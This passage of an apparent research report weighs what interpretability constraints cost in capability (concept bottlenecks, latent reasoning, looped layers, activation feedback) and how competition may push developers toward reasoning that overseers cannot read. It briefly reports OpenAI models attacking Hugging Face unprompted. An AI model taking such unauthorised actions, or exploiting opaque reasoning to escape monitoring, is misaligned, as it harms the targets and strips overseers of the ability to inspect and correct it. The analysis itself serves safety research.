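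Rounding concepts to yes or no (making them "hard") also discards information. Suppose gulls have three markings that terns lack, and the model gives the markings probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05. After rounding, two of the three favour "gull". But if the markings are independent evidence, the unrounded values put the odds of "gull" at (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 1 to 8. Almudévar and colleagues did not round their values, but their strictest models held each one close to a fixed target. On three sets of photographs, these models were 2.4 to 4.1 points less accurate than ordinary concept models. Some of that loss probably came from removing legitimate uncertainty and some from removing leaked information, but the experiment does not separate the two.

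The final predictor can also be too simple. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two markings", however accurate the concepts are. A predictor with more layers can learn such rules, but it is harder for people to follow. How much accuracy a simpler predictor loses depends on the task. Koh and colleagues lost almost none when they reduced their X-ray predictor to a single linear layer.

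On the bird task, the incomplete list of concepts hurt performance far more than the restrictions on concept values did. Developers can add concepts, but they would have to know in advance which ones a task will need.

### What recovers the accuracy

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number, so the list for "grey wings" can also record the shade and pattern of the grey. Gao and colleagues say these models restrict the final predictor to linear combinations of the lists, so that people can still attribute part of the output to each concept.

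A list of 16 32-bit numbers can hold 512 bits, but recording whether the wings are grey takes only one. Almudévar and colleagues warn that models that use such lists may be less interpretable than ordinary concept models because the extra capacity tends to increase leakage. Such models are also harder to correct. In an ordinary concept model, a person can replace 0.7 with 1, but many different lists could mean "grey wings present", so the designers have to choose one to insert. That list may overwrite the shade and pattern that the model was using.

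An unnamed channel recovers accuracy more directly and can leave the concept values cleaner, but the overseer doesn't know what the channel carries. It could carry a shortcut, such as a background that happened to appear with one species in training. Espinosa Zarlenga considers shortcuts a legitimate safety concern but a general problem with neural networks. That is true, but a strict bottleneck with a well-chosen list of concepts could block some shortcuts that an unnamed channel lets through.

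In language models, Madsen and colleagues found only a small penalty that stayed fixed with scale. But Steerling-8B relies on unnamed concepts and a remainder as well as its named concepts.

### Continuous thoughts

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced COCONUT, the best-known early attempt to replace written reasoning. It was built on the small language model GPT-2. After reading a question, the model feeds its last layer's activations back in as its next input instead of choosing a word. It repeats this a set number of times before it writes the answer.

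The researchers first trained the model on complete written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with "continuous thoughts", then the first two steps, and so on. At each stage they graded only the remaining text, so nothing required a thought to mean the same as the step it replaced.

COCONUT did better than written reasoning on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model has to find a path through a network of statements. Writing "every A is a B" commits a model to that branch, whereas a list of activations can keep several branches open. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), committing to a word risks an early mistake but allows precise computation.

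Later work gave reasons to doubt how much COCONUT's thoughts contributed. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing them hardly changed the model's answers, while disturbing written reasoning did change answers. COCONUT also exploited biases in the test data. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models above 1 billion weights, and that the gap widened as models grew.

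Fan and colleagues narrowed the gap with LOTUS, which places blocks of blank positions between the question and the answer, one block for each expected step. The model processes all the blocks at once and refines its activations over several passes. In training, it learns to predict at each position the corresponding word of a written solution. In a model with 3 billion weights, LOTUS came within 1 point of written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and did better on average on problems from other sources. Its reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning that used compact formulas and 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning in ordinary sentences.

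The main gain was speed, and LOTUS needed written solutions to learn from. Training on these solutions also made the model easier to read. The researchers recovered most of the expected steps by converting its activations into words. However, the model computes its answer from the activations, not from those words, so a readout could be accurate but incomplete.

### Looped layers

Looping makes a network deeper without adding weights, but every extra pass uses more compute. Studies that compare a looped model with an ordinary one of the same size therefore give the looped model more compute. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less compute, but it doesn't name the studies behind that figure. Experiments that control for compute have found much smaller gains, and sometimes none.

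*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that run the same number of layers, some with separate weights for each layer and some with shared weights. Running a block *r* times was worth about r^0.46 separate blocks, so two passes were worth about 1.4 blocks and four about 1.9. At equal compute, the models with shared weights did worse.

That comparison also gave the looped models fewer weights. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, avoids this by using mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token, so developers can add weights without adding much computation. In one model, the researchers ran the middle 6 of 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, they cut the width from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then restored the lost weights by raising the number of experts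 per layer from 192 to 288. They also matched the memory needed for earlier tokens.

With everything matched, looping saved 6.8 to 10.0 percent of training compute at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 14.7 to 18.0 percent at 10²¹. The largest models had 54 billion weights, of which about 1.6 billion were active for each token. The estimated saving at 10²² is about 20 percent or more, but that is beyond the range of the data, and two of the three uncertainty intervals extend to zero. Three or four passes did worse than two because the model had to be even narrower. The recommended design therefore runs only 1.5 times as many layers in sequence as an ordinary model, which would add little to its opaque serial depth.

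Researchers at Meta also found diminishing returns. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, model the effective size of a looped network as

N_eff = N + κ₁N_loop(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂))

where *N* is the number of weights, N_loop the number in the looped part, *R* the number of passes, and κ₁ and κ₂ fitted constants. The gain can never exceed κ₁N_loop. If κ₂ were 2, the second pass would provide 39 percent of that maximum, and five passes would reach 86 percent. After fitting the formula to models with up to eight passes, the researchers predicted the loss at 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula without a ceiling. Having more experts raises the ceiling.

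In a larger test, a looped model with 1.3 billion weights matched an ordinary one with 2.9 billion on reasoning benchmarks. Both took the same compute to train, but the looped model took more to run.

Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models of up to 1 billion weights with up to 32 passes. The gains from adding passes eventually levelled off or reversed, and some runs became unstable. At 300 million weights, an ordinary model with twice as many layers outperformed a looped one trained with similar compute, even when each pass had its own small adjustments to the weights. Looping saved compute compared with training a small model on a very large amount of text. It slows text generation because each pass has to wait for the one before, although a variant that runs the passes in parallel gave good results.

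The ceiling suggests that developers would gain little by adding passes indefinitely to current designs. However, *Parcae* (2026) found that, with model size fixed, the best average number of passes grew with about the 0.40 power of training compute, or 2.5 times for every tenfold increase. A developer who had to keep a model small, for example to run it on a phone, might therefore want more passes as training compute grew.

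### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written words but send activations alongside them. The input for each new token is

x = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where *h* is the last layer's activations at the previous token, *e* is the list of numbers for the word the model has just written, and W_H and W_G are learned tables. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The word thus controls how much of each activation gets through.

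Wang and colleagues point out that this does not change how serial computation grows with the length of the text, because an ordinary transformer already feeds each word back into its first layer. However, it adds a second path alongside the text, which overseers cannot read. Wang and colleagues' model has 24 layers, so across 1,000 tokens the longest stretch of unreadable computation grows from 24 layers to about 24,000.

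The table shows the percentage of problems that models with 1 billion weights solved after instruction training. The full-bandwidth model needed 1.5 times the training compute of an ordinary model trained on the same text.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
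| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Feedback improved results on all four tests and added less than 1 percent to the compute needed to generate each token. The gains are modest, and the 2.6 points on MATH-500 amount to 13 problems. A fair comparison would also include an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens, which would have used the same training compute. Feedback didn't consistently help on MATH-500 before instruction training. Wang and colleagues say their models match or approach ordinary ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text, so most of the benefit is that the models need less data and give better answers for nearly the same compute per token.

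The feedback also tended to shorten the written reasoning of models without instruction training, as one would expect if they no longer had to put some intermediate results into words. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the models had learned from examples that wrote out every step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor and suggest that overseers could read the activations with probes.

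The constraint also creates a practical obstacle for reinforcement learning, which developers use to produce their strongest reasoning models. This training often requires calculating how likely a model is to produce text that another version of it wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this for all the tokens at once, but exact feedback requires processing them one at a time, in order. The researchers propose approximations but have not tested them in reinforcement learning.

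### Bottlenecks that cost little or helped

Some constraints have reduced capability only slightly or even improved it. Networks with a shared workspace learned some tasks better than networks without one. Harpy, whose compiled network was readable, outperformed the more flexible Hearsay-II. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a coding model wrote more correct programs after training that also made its reasoning more informative. Bottlenecks seem to help when the restriction suits the task, as the ten X-ray concepts did, but a general-purpose model has no single task to design a restriction around.

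### When rivals do not bear the cost

Even a small loss of capability can change what developers build. Suppose two companies would both prefer that all AI systems be easy to monitor. A company that gives up readable reasoning gets the whole performance gain, while the added risk falls on everyone. Each may give it up because it expects the other to. The forum post *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* compares latent reasoning to a knob that competition may push companies to keep turning, even if OpenAI has turned it only slightly.

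*SMELT* reports that looping saves 14.7 to 18.0 percent of training compute, so a company without it needs 1.17 to 1.22 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Sheffield and colleagues assume in their projection, going without looping would delay the company by five to six weeks. A company might accept that delay, but perhaps not if its lead is only a few weeks. The estimate is rough because it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the saving was still growing at the largest budget tested.

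The argument also assumes that readable reasoning is worth little to the company that keeps it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. Companies do have an incentive to use unwritten reasoning, because it is harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's output. But companies can already withhold the reasoning text, which weakens that incentive.

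Disclosure is one reply, since companies would have less reason to be the first to adopt a more opaque design if they could verify that their rivals had not done so. This is part of the case for the regular, externally checked reports that Redwood Research (2026) proposes. According to Constantin, the European Union's code of practice already has companies report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. But reports could also speed up imitation by revealing that a rival had gained an advantage.

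Rules shared by all developers would address the incentive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for serial thought, at least until interpretability methods offer similar insight. But it qualifies this advice with "all else equal", which excludes the cases that the competition argument is about. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) takes the firmer position that gains in capability cannot be allowed to reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A binding rule would need a measure that evaluators could check, such as opaque serial depth.

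Customers might also pay for readable systems, especially in medicine, law and finance, but there is little evidence yet of how many would. Guide Labs sells access to Steerling-8B, but Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of leading models, and looping appeals to them if it lowers their bills. A hospital that wants reasons for a diagnosis also may not need monitoring that would catch an agent hiding its intentions.

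Developers' choices so far are mixed. OpenAI reportedly used looped layers in Astra, but its researchers told critics that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, which passes activations between drafts, and then published a study of how readable they were. Guide Labs kept a remainder in Steerling-8B after a version without one performed worse. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance are developing latent designs, but this doesn't show that the companies have decided to sell them. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with close to the depth of a full-bandwidth transformer. These companies have accepted some loss of legibility for better performance, but none is known to have given up readable reasoning in a leading model.

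| Design | What is constrained | Measured cost of the constraint | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | The output depends only on 112 named concepts | 2.4 to 6.8 points of accuracy on birds | 11,788 photographs |
| Short concept list (Espinosa Zarlenga) | The output depends only on 22 named concepts | About 26 points, compared with adding 500 unnamed units | The same bird photographs |
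| Minimal concept bottleneck (Almudévar and colleagues) | Each value carries only its own concept | 2.4 to 4.1 points, compared with ordinary concept models | Three sets of photographs |
| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | Most of each score comes from named or discovered concepts | A small, fixed increase in loss | Penalty estimated on smaller models; final model 8 billion weights |
| Written reasoning instead of LOTUS (Fan and colleagues) | Intermediate steps have to be words | No accuracy lost on GSM8K; reasoning takes 2.5 to 6.9 times as long | 3 billion weights |
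| No looping (*SMELT*) | Each layer runs once per token | Forgoes a saving of 6.8 to 18.0 percent of training compute | Up to 54 billion weights, 1.6 billion active |
| No looping (Ekbote and colleagues) | Each layer runs once per token | None at similar training compute, if the ordinary model has twice the layers | 300 million weights |
| No feedback of activations (Wang and colleagues) | Only words return to the first layer | 1.1 to 2.6 points on four tests, but training needs only two-thirds of the compute | 1 billion weights |
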